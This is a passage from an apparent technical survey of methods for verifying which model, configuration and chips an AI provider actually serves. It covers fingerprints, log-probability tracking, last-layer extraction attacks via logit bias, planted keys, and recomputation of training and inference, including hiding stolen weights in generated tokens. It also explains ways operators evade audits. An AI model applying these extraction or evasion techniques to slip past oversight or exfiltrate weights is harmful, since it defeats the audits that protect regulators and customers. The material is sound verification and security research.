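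An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for deciding which services deserve a closer look but too high for an accusation, since about 12 of 165 honest models would fail. The rate would probably be higher in real audits, because the honest comparisons behind this figure were between two halves of one collection of answers. When Bruckner compared the same model at two different providers, the typical distance rose from 0.140 to 0.227, against 0.463 for different models. In 10 of these 34 comparisons, the two providers' answers were further apart than those of the closest 5% of different models. Some of those providers may have altered the model, but ordinary differences in serving software could also contribute.

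The study also left out models that always reason at length before answering, because their final word comes from a different process. These include some of the models customers pay most for.

### Identifying a configuration

Many fingerprinting methods are designed to protect a developer's intellectual property by recognising a stolen model even after the thief has modified it. A regulator's approval covers only the configuration it examined, so it needs a method that detects modifications. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to stop them refusing harmful requests. LLMmap, a fingerprinting method, generally identified these as the original, safe models.

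FLIPS asks the model to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the sequence into zeros and ones. It then applies a standard set of tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that checks random number generators for patterns. The test results and other statistics of the sequence go to a classifier made of decision trees.

The sequences are far from random. For most pairs of words, the two words' probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps one word was clearly more likely, and which one depended on the weights, the hidden instructions and the precision. The pattern in the sequence therefore reflects all three, as well as the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness the serving software adds.

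Richardeau and colleagues built 237 configurations from 25 open-weight models by varying the temperature, hidden instructions and precision, and by including five abliterated versions. FLIPS picked the right configuration 77% of the time with 32 queries and 83% with 64. A version of LLMmap retrained for the same task never exceeded 33%.

But these figures apply only if the regulator already has the configuration on file, and an operator who breaks the rules is likely to use one that isn't. Richardeau and colleagues tested this by hiding a tenth of the configurations from the classifier and letting it flag a configuration as "unseen". It flagged 41% of the tests on hidden configurations, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 tests, 96 of them on hidden configurations, that means about 39 correct flags and 133 false ones. When the classifier matched a hidden configuration to a known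 one, the two differed in a single respect, such as instructions or temperature, nine times out of ten.

This is a serious weakness for enforcement, because removing one safety instruction is such a change. Richardeau and colleagues assume an honest provider and compare their method to licence plates, which criminals can forge but which are still useful for ordinary traffic. FLIPS could help a regulator track which approved version a cooperative company is running, but it is less likely to catch a company that has secretly made a new one.

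### Small changes, mixed answers and recognised tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested text-only methods against providers that try to avoid detection. Asking the model its name was one of the weakest methods, since a provider can add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA". Even without such an instruction, models rarely gave correct answers about their size or precision.

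Several of the more sophisticated methods also failed to detect quantisation. Classifiers that had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work scored about 50%, no better than guessing, at telling a model from its 8-bit version. Standard exams were little better. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A difference this small doesn't help a verifier who has to confirm the declared precision.

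A provider can also mix answers from the declared model with answers from a substitute. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with 70-billion-weight Llama models, the MMD test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version. The formula explains why. MMD is a squared distance, so if a share ε of the answers comes from the substitute,

MMD(mixture) = ε² × MMD(full substitution)

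With ε = 0.2, only 4% of the original signal remains, so the verifier would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it, or about 6,250 instead of 250. With ε = 0.1, it would need 100 times as many. A provider that diverts 10% of its traffic saves only a tenth as much money as one that diverts all of it, which limits the damage to customers. A regulator might care more if those 10% of users are talking to a model that nobody approved.

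Newer methods work better when only some requests go to a substitute model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers or strings and estimate what share of requests went to the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each answer under the declared model and looks for individual answers that would be odd at any temperature. A substitute produces such answers, whereas a change of temperature shifts the whole distribution. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. At 6.9%, a customer who ran the test every week would get three or four false alarms a year.

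Honest services differ for many reasons, so false alarms are hard to avoid. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers with randomness switched off and compared the answers with those from a local copy of the model. The answers never matched exactly. *AgentProv* reports that text comparisons can also lead to a false accusation of substitution just because an honest provider adds its own hidden system prompt. It proposes giving the model a set of tools, such as programs it could call, and recording which ones it chooses, because these choices depend much less on the provider's instructions. For the same reason, the test suits a customer who only wants to know whether the model is genuine, but not a regulator who wants to know whether the safety instructions are still in place.

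The hardest problem is that a provider may recognise the test, then send suspected test prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Published exam questions are easy to spot, and so are statistical tests that send the same prompt many times. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions and scattering them among normal requests, since there are endless ways to ask for a random colour. That seems sensible, but he has not yet tested whether a model's favourite answers stay the same when the question is reworded.

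*KBF* (2026) reports the strongest results against resellers. Its method compares a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API, using questions near the limits of what the model knows. It detected all 155 model substitutions in its experiments, and auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. None of the 16 control tests raised a false alarm, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. The controls also compared an official service with itself, which is easier than clearing an honest reseller that runs the model with its own software and instructions.

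Cai and colleagues conclude that no text-only method is reliable against a determined provider. They found token log-probabilities more informative where a service offers them, and favour enclaves as the strongest remedy.

### How rounding exposes the chip and the software

Exact matches fail even between honest providers because computers round numbers. Addition on paper gives the same total in any order, but a computer that rounds after each step may not. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, give an example that rounds to whole numbers:

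- (100.4 + 0.4) rounds to 101, and 101 + 0.5 rounds to 102.
- (0.4 + 0.5) rounds to 1, and 100.4 + 1 rounds to 101.

A GPU splits a large matrix multiplication into many small sums. Different chips and programs add these up in different orders, so their rounding errors can differ. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) ran a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. Monfared and colleagues use this rounding fingerprint to tie the answers in their memory test to a type of chip.

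Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the setup running a known language model from the logits or log-probabilities the model returned. It chose among 18 combinations of three GPU types, two number formats and three versions of the software that computes attention, one of the main steps in a language model. With 256 requests it was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It was much less reliable on models it had not been trained on. Some pairs of chips with very similar designs, such as Nvidia's RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti, rounded numbers so similarly that the researchers could not tell them apart.

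Many services don't return these scores, and a tiny rounding difference rarely changes the text, because it can do so only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Wimbauer and colleagues therefore looked for prompts that produce near ties. One asks whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an A100, the model gave "No" a probability of 62%. On an H100 with different attention software, it gave the two answers equal probability, and with different serving software on the same type of chip, it gave "Yes" 56%. Other prompts ask the model to recall a string of rare characters, find a number in a long text or repeat a sentence 100 times.

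The researchers tested 30 systems built from four serving programs, six types of attention software and three GPU types. They used three small models with up to about 7 billion weights.

| What the classifier identified | Guessing | No randomness | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving program | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
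| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

(Average accuracy over the three models. With randomness, the researchers repeated each prompt 50 times.)

With randomness switched off, as few as 113 prompts identified all three components, although identifying a system can take several hundred. A customer who pays extra for H100s could use this method to check that the service runs on them, if it allows a temperature of zero. The verifier must know the model and the hidden instructions, and must have built a similar system to learn from. Wimbauer and colleagues note that this is infeasible for the private software of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The method also identifies only the type of chip, so it can't show where the chip is or whether it was smuggled there.

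### What ordinary queries give away

These checks pose almost no risk to users' privacy, because the verifier writes every prompt and sees only the answers to those prompts, not users' conversations.

The weights are also fairly safe. The verifier receives only what an ordinary customer could buy. One of Bruckner's audits uses 240 one-word answers. If each is a single token carrying at most 17.6 bits, the audit returns at most about 4,200 bits, and copying 1 TB of weights at that rate would take almost 2 billion audits.

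Getting reference answers can be harder than querying the model being tested. For an open-weight model, the verifier can download the weights and generate the answers itself. For a closed model, it needs answers from a source it trusts, normally the developer's official API. This works well against a dishonest reseller, but not if the developer is under suspicion. Comparing the official service with itself can show only that the model has changed since the last test. A regulator could ask the developer to run the approved model under supervision and record its answers as the reference. The developer could keep its weights private, but it would have to make a new recording with every update, and the regulator would have to be sure that the right model was running.

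The answers can also reveal facts about the operator that the verifier did not set out to learn. FLIPS distinguishes between known sets of hidden instructions and between levels of precision, so a competitor could use it to find out how a rival cuts costs. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples of one model usually are. He presents such findings as statistical anomalies, not accusations.

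An attacker who learns which serving program a service uses knows which security flaws to try. Wimbauer and colleagues note that researchers recently disclosed critical flaws in vLLM and SGLang, two of the most popular serving programs. Some of these flaws let an attacker run code on the server. A successful break-in could expose the model's weights and users' conversations, which the fingerprint itself does not contain.

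An operator has few ways to prevent this. Adding noise to the calculations would change some answers and interfere with honest verification. Wimbauer and colleagues consider limits on the number and length of prompts the easiest defence, but an attacker can get around them by opening several accounts. Keeping the software up to date would remove the known flaws without hiding anything.

The operator also has no say in who runs the test. When a verifier uses a sensor or a copy of the logs, the operator can negotiate what the verifier records and insist on an information barrier. But anyone with an account can collect a model's answers, analyse them however they like and publish the result. Bruckner argues that ordinary queries within a paid quota raise no issue of consent, and he did not contact the companies before publishing. He released the raw answers so that the companies could contest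 his findings, which is important when a method is wrong about one in 14 honest services.

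## What token probabilities and secret keys give away

Some APIs return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens along with the text. A verifier can use them to detect much smaller changes than text-only tests can, at far lower cost. The model computes these values from the logits, the output of its last layer, and researchers have used them to copy that layer from commercial models.

### Detecting a change from a single token

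Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a very small test. The verifier sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log-probabilities, usually 5 to 20 of them. It does this ten times, then ten times more at a later date or with another service. The test statistic is the average gap between the two batches:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

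Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and a(i) and b(i) are token i's average log-probabilities in the two batches. A permutation test like the one in model equality testing shows whether chance could explain the gap.

One token can be enough to detect a change to a model, because retraining or quantisation usually changes all of the model's weights, which affects even its reply to the prompt "x". Suppose a change raises one token's probability from 30% to 31%. A verifier who sees only text would need about 33,000 answers from each version to detect this reliably. A verifier who sees log-probabilities could detect it in a single reply, because the token's log-probability rises by 0.03, provided random variation is smaller than that.

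Chauvin and colleagues compared their test with two others on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. They made these versions by retraining the models on 1 to 512 examples, adding noise to the weights or setting some weights to zero.

| Test | Overall score | Smallest share of weights whose removal it detected well | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024, or fewer | $0.14 |
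| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model equality testing on text | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

(The score is the chance that an altered model looks more different from the original than the original does from itself. Guessing would give 0.5.)

All three tests had trouble with low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of new weights to a model. In one of the models, a single step of low-rank adaptation changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary retraining.

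### Random variation in production

The same model often returns slightly different log-probabilities for the same prompt. A GPU processes several users' requests together, and the other requests affect its rounding. Successive requests may also reach different GPUs. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for "x" fluctuated around an average. Averaging ten replies removes much of this variation, but a change that is small compared with what remains will go unnoticed.

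The 0.915 score may be somewhat optimistic. Chauvin and colleagues mixed their test prompts with real users' requests to reproduce the first kind of variation, but they ran everything on one type of GPU. Moving a service to new GPUs can also shift the averages permanently, and their test can't distinguish that shift from a change of model.

Cai and colleagues found that differences in serving software and GPU type affect log-probabilities as well as text, even within the first 20 tokens. A verifier therefore gets a cleaner result by comparing a service's log-probabilities with earlier readings from the same service than with readings from a copy of the model on the verifier's machine. A regulator would still have to establish that the first readings came from the approved model.

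Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. They set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, but they had no way to confirm what had happened, and some of the changes may have been new hardware or software. Of the four providers whose responses they report, two declined to give details and two never answered.

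The test works only where an API returns log-probabilities. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach, 164 returned them. Requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter later had to generate at least 16 tokens of output, which would raise the cost of a year's monitoring from $0.14 to a little under $2. Operators can obstruct the test much more effectively by withholding log-probabilities, and they have a good reason to do so.

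### Why the scores expose the last layer

In its final step, a language model has a hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers that summarises the text so far. It multiplies this by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary, to get the logits:

z = W × h

*V* may be 100,000 while *d* is only a few thousand. The model then produces 100,000 scores from only *d* numbers, so most combinations of scores are impossible.

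A toy model with five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers shows what an outsider can learn from this. Let the rows of *W* be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 2). Three prompts might give these scores:

| Hidden state | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | −10 | 10 |
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 7 | −2 | 17 |

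The outsider sees the scores but not the hidden states or *W*. The third row of scores is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Any further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two rows, so the outsider concludes that *d* is 2. All of the model's outputs lie on a plane in five-dimensional space.

The outsider can also work out that C always equals A + B and that E always equals 3A + 2B. This comes close to knowing *W*, but one ambiguity remains. If the operator doubled every number in *W* and halved every hidden state, the scores would be the same. More generally, for any invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*,

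W × h = (W × G) × (G⁻¹ × h)

so the scores alone can't show whether the last layer is *W* or *W* × *G*.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no output is an exact mixture of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to a set of outputs, and look for a sharp drop in those contributions. An API that returns log-probabilities instead of logits offers no protection, because the two differ only by a constant for each prompt, which an attacker can subtract.

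### What researchers extracted from commercial models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this property on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens. But it also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushes them into the top five alongside R, the token that normally comes first. If y is a returned log-probability, then for each of the four tokens

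z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

Repeating this for every group of four tokens recovers all the scores for one prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that takes 25,000 queries for each prompt, and the attacker needs more than *d* prompts.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
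| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were right. For ada and babbage, the copied layer matched the real one almost exactly, apart from the unknown matrix *G*. Carlini and colleagues did not copy the last layer of the other three models, and they deleted the data they had collected.

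Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, made the same discovery independently. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000, and found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed the model's true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the estimate. Models of that width typically have around 7 billion weights, so they inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token. This inference is weaker evidence than the measurement, since it depends on OpenAI having followed common practice.

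If that guess is right, the last layer contains about 410 million weights, or 6% of those the model uses for each token. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, whose operations are not simple matrix multiplications. So the attack mainly reveals architectural information that a competitor might value, and that a verifier who only wants to confirm the model's identity doesn't need.

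OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted logit bias. Withholding log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until it overtakes the leading token, and the bias required reveals the gap between their scores. The best version of this attack takes 3.7 queries per score, versus 0.25 when the API returns log-probabilities. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovered all the scores without logit bias.

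### Recovering the prompt

Next-token probabilities also contain information about the text the model was given. If a service's hidden instructions are about aviation, the word "runway" might become slightly more likely even in reply to an unrelated question. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris and colleagues used this information to reconstruct hidden prompts.

Their method needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which take a long time to collect. But once somebody has mapped the plane that a model's outputs lie on, the first *d* scores determine the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cut the queries needed per output for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from about 25,000 to about 800. Attackers can also share the map, so only one of them has to make it.

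*What do your logits know?* (2026) shows that even a short list can leak information. The researchers used the 20 highest logits to predict details that the query had not asked about, with better than chance accuracy. This reveals much less than reading the text would, but some commercial APIs return 20 values.

A verifier that writes its own prompts can learn about the operator's hidden instructions this way, but nothing about users. The danger to users comes from logs of real conversations. These attacks suggest that deleting the text from those logs and keeping the log-probabilities would not make them anonymous, at least if they contain probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

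### A signature made of secret parameters

The plane that reveals the hidden dimension also identifies the model. If a service claimed to run the toy model but returned the scores (3, 4, 7, −2, 16), the claim would be false, because E must be 17 when A is 3 and B is 4. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia 70M, a small open model whose developers published many copies saved during its training. An output from one copy fitted that copy's plane but not the planes of the copies before and after it.

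The plane also gives a verifier some idea of what has changed. If a fixed prompt gets new scores but the plane stays the same, the operator has probably changed the hidden instructions or retrained only the earlier layers. If the plane has moved too, the last layer has changed, as it would in a full retraining. A regulator could use this to decide what to ask the operator.

But anyone who has collected *d* independent outputs can mix them to fake new ones that lie on the plane. Averaging the first two rows of the toy table gives (2.5, 2.5, 5, 0, 12.5), which follows all the model's rules even though the model could not have produced it.

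*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter test. Nearly all current models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last multiplication. In the toy table every hidden state has length 5, so A² + B² is always 25, and the outputs lie on an ellipse within the plane. The faked output fails because 2.5² + 2.5² is 12.5, not 25. In experiments with four families of open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other model's.

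To fake this signature, an outsider would first have to find the ellipse. Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would take about 8.4 million complete outputs from a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. The time to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling the dimension multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues found the ellipse for a model with a million weights and a hidden dimension of 64. They can't rule out a faster method, so they call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable.

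The verifier needs the ellipse to check the signature, and the ellipse describes the model's last layer, so the operator would have to hand over the same weights that Carlini and colleagues copied. Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipse to a shared cryptographic key, which lets anyone who can check a message also forge one.

The operator also holds the key, so it could run a cheaper model and shift the scores onto the declared model's ellipse before returning them. The signature therefore helps a developer expose impostors who don't have its weights, but gives a regulator little protection against the developer.

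*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order in which a model ranks its tokens, not their probabilities. The toy model's five tokens have 120 possible orders, but *W* can produce only 20 of them, because each of the ten pairs of tokens changes places twice as the hidden state turns through a full circle. In a real model, the rankings it can produce are a tiny share of the total. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, Pythia 70M could no longer produce any of the 100 complete rankings tested.

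They prove that constructing a new last layer to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. It may still be possible to fake individual rankings, a question they leave open. The verifier still needs the last layer to check a ranking, and the rankings have to be long. Distinguishing the 8-billion-weight Olmo 3 from its instruction-tuned version took a ranking of the top 2,481 tokens.

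### Keys planted by the owner

An owner can also plant a key that makes a model recognisable from its text, by training the model to give a set answer to a secret prompt. If a service later gives that answer to the prompt, it is probably running the model or something derived from it. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) describes this method, which began as a way to prove ownership of stolen models.

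Boniardi and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "List the first three US presidents", which would make a poor key because most models would answer it correctly. A useful key needs an answer that no other model would give, such as a made-up word in response to a nonsense phrase.

A single correct answer can be strong evidence, but sending the prompt reveals it to the operator. A cheating operator can save the prompt and its answer, then return the saved answer whenever the prompt appears again. The verifier must therefore assume that it can use each key only once.

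This uses up keys quickly if the operator substitutes another model for only some requests. Suppose it diverts 10% of requests at random, and the substitute never gives the right answer to a key. The chance that n keys all get the right answer is 0.9ⁿ, so the verifier needs 29 keys to have a 95% chance of catching the operator. A weekly check with 29 keys would use about 1,500 a year, and the owner would have to plant them all before releasing the model.

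The test also depends on keeping the keys from the operator. This works when a developer checks a cloud company that hosts its model, or gives keys to customers who want to check a reseller. Separate keys for each customer would limit the damage if one leaked. But if the developer runs the service itself, it knows every key and could train a cheaper model to give the same answers. A regulator could not solve this by supplying its own keys, because the developer would see them during training.

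Planted keys reveal almost nothing about a model's weights or its users, which is an advantage over log-probabilities. But they are weaker evidence that a company is running the approved model because, like other fingerprints meant for recognising stolen models, they might still work after the company had retrained it to ignore its safety rules.

An owner who wants to prove ownership in public has to avoid revealing all its keys at once. Before releasing the model, it can publish a hash of each key combined with random data. This commits the owner to the keys without revealing them, and the publication date shows that the owner did not invent them after seeing the suspect model. In a dispute, the owner reveals one key. A judge checks it against the published hash and sends the key's prompt to the suspect model.

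With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner might not have to reveal even that one. The owner would prove that it knows a prompt and an answer that match the published hash, and that the suspect model gives that answer to that prompt. The judge would learn only that both statements are true, so the owner could use the key again. But the owner needs the suspect model's weights to construct the proof, so the method suits disputes over models whose weights are public. It doesn't suit a model behind an API, because the operator has to receive the prompt to answer it.

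### What an operator can offer instead

If an operator withholds log-probabilities, the verifier can only use text-only tests, which were less accurate and at least 1,000 times as expensive in Chauvin and colleagues' comparison. Their log-probability test needs much less access than the extraction attacks do. It uses one prompt and no logit bias, so the operator can avoid most of this loss by removing logit bias and still returning log-probabilities.

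The operator can also limit how many different prompts get log-probabilities. Outputs from 500 prompts contain at most 500 linearly independent rows, so they can show only that the hidden dimension is at least 500. The limit should be well below the true dimension, and preferably a round number, since a limit equal to the dimension would reveal it. If customers can pool their results, the limit has to apply to their combined prompts, which is difficult for a public API but simple for one named auditor.

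The auditor should choose the prompts, because if both sides agree on a fixed list, the operator can store the right log-probabilities or send those prompts to the genuine model. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their test, which always sends the same letter. It is suited to catching undisclosed updates by a basically honest operator, but a determined cheat could get around it.

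Adding noise to log-probabilities makes extraction less accurate, but it also makes them less useful to customers. Carlini and colleagues simulated noise that stays the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt. This noise would cancel out when a verifier compares a service with its own past, as long as the operator never changed the noise, but it would interfere with a comparison against a reference copy. Rounding the log-probabilities should also make extraction less accurate, although Chauvin and colleagues did not measure how much it would weaken their test. Quantising the model itself gives no protection. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same hidden dimension from a 7-billion-weight Llama model at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

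An operator could also share token rankings. Complete rankings are enough to copy the last layer approximately, but Finlayson and colleagues found in 2026 that shorter lists can prevent this and still identify the model. The operator could give an auditor the last layer in confidence, along with rankings for prompts the auditor chooses. This would allow very precise checks against impostors, but the auditor would have to protect the layer as carefully as the operator does. An auditor who only needs to know whether the model has changed can use a limited number of log-probabilities without holding the layer.

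## Re-running a sample of the work on a trusted machine

Fingerprints and log-probabilities let a verifier judge whether a model's outputs look right. A verifier with access to a powerful enough computer can instead repeat some of the operator's work and see whether the results are the same. This method, recomputation, takes four steps:

1. The operator gives the verifier a hash of the model's weights. This commits the operator to those weights, because any others would have a different hash.
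2. As the model works, the operator records its inputs, outputs and settings, and gives the verifier hashes of these records.
3. The verifier chooses some of the records at random.
4. A machine the verifier trusts loads the committed weights, repeats the chosen work and compares its results with the records.

The verifier must choose which pieces of work to re-run only after receiving the hashes, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could do just those pieces honestly. The operator can reduce the hashes to a single one that covers every record by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on. To prove later that one record was among a million, it supplies that record and about 20 hashes.

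The results seldom match exactly because of rounding differences, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Widening the tolerance reduces false accusations but makes it easier for a cheating operator to make changes unnoticed.

### How many records to check

Suppose a share *f* of the records breaks the declaration, for example because a cheaper model wrote those answers. If the trusted machine recognises every bad record it re-runs, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

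1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives these values:

| Records checked | Chance of finding one if 1% are bad | Chance of finding one if 0.1% are bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

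The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million. But rarer violations take more checks to find. If one answer in a million breaks the rules, the verifier needs about 3 million checks for a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling can catch an operator that routinely serves the wrong model, but it will probably miss a single forbidden request.

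### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

A training run can last for months, and repeating all of it would cost as much as the original. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking training by repeating only short stretches. Built-in software on each training chip would pause the chip at random moments, copy the weights in its memory to the operator's storage and save a hash of the copy for inspectors. The random timing would keep the operator from swapping in other weights just beforehand. Each chip holds only part of a large model, but even a part identifies the run, because a different run would almost never produce the same millions of numbers.

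For every hash that inspectors find, the operator has to supply a training transcript. This contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. A trusted machine starts from one checkpoint, trains for *k* steps on the recorded data and compares its result with the next checkpoint:

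‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

Here W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the recomputed one, the bars stand for the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance for rounding errors that build up over *k* steps. Shavit took this test from earlier work on proving who had trained a model.

Inspectors also need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s does a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, which takes nearly 3,900 chips at full speed. If each of those chips saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of them will hold at least one by the end of the run. A chip picked at random from the company's 100,000 then has a 3.7% chance of containing evidence, and checking 62 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding some.

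Larger runs use more chips, so they take fewer inspections to find. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million faster chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot from the permitted part of a run doesn't show that the run exceeded the limit.

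The main unsolved problem is that the operator could forge the transcript. The operator knows what happened, and a government might spend more on the forgery than on the training run. A forger could falsely claim that a snapshot shows the random weights a run started from, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Inspectors can block both tricks by requiring starting weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed.

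The operator could also commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know which weights the snapshots will contain. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run. Researchers had already found ways to fool the original test, and Shavit left a provably secure replacement to future work.

Chipmakers would also have to supply the snapshot software. Shavit expected to exempt some chips because training was hard to distinguish from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. With the telemetry and classifiers described earlier, fewer chips might now need to be exempt.

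A transcript contains nearly everything a competitor could want, including the data, the methods and the weights at many stages of training. The operator would therefore give the verifier only hashes and load the transcript itself into a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no network connection. The cluster would report whether the transcript was genuine and whether the run followed the rules.

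### Repeating an answer with the same random seed

Serving is easier to check than training, because each answer is a small job that the trusted machine can repeat separately. The difficulty is that serving software picks tokens partly at random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gets around this by recording the seed, a number from which the software computes all its random choices. Popular serving software such as vLLM adds a random number g(i), derived from the seed, to the logarithm of each token's probability p(i), and picks the token with the largest total:

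log p(i) + g(i)

The trusted machine can recreate every g(i) from the seed. If it also computes the same probabilities, it must arrive at the same token.

The trusted machine can process the prompt and the recorded answer together, as in prefill, and obtain the probabilities for every position in one pass instead of generating the answer again one token at a time. This uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as decoding. It also prevents one rounding difference from changing the rest of the answer, since the machine evaluates each position using the recorded text before it.

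When the recorded token isn't the one with the largest total, the machine estimates how likely it is that small numerical errors caused the mismatch. Suppose "large" has a total of 3.10 and "big" has 3.09, but the operator recorded "big". If the error in each total has a standard deviation of 0.01, "big" would win about 24% of the time, so the verifier should accept it. If "big" had a total of 2.60 instead, it would practically never win through numerical errors, so something else must have caused the mismatch.

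The paper is meant to counter a hacker who hides stolen weights in the answers. The hacker has to use tokens that the verifier would accept. If a position has *m* such tokens, the choice among them can carry at most log₂(m) bits. Most positions have only one acceptable token, so they can't carry any hidden data.

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. About 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got the worst possible likelihood score, which would have caused many false alarms. They therefore called a low-scoring token dangerous only if it was also outside the model's top choices, for example its top eight. This rule limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity for carrying hidden data, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

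The paper gives that last figure as 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, in its list of contributions but as 10⁻², or 1%, in its abstract. Its graphs show the rate in per cent, so 0.01% seems more likely. The rate applies to single tokens, so the chance that an honest answer of 500 tokens contains at least one that looks dangerous is about 5% at the lower rate and more than 99% at the higher one.

An example about a 1 TB model also uses a confusing unit. The paper says that a service sending "1000Gb" a day would leak the model in about a day without monitoring and in more than 200 days with it. Gb normally means gigabits, and at 1,000 gigabits a day the unmonitored leak would take eight days. The example works only if Gb here means gigabytes, though the slowdown is 200-fold with either unit.

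### From catching thieves to checking operators

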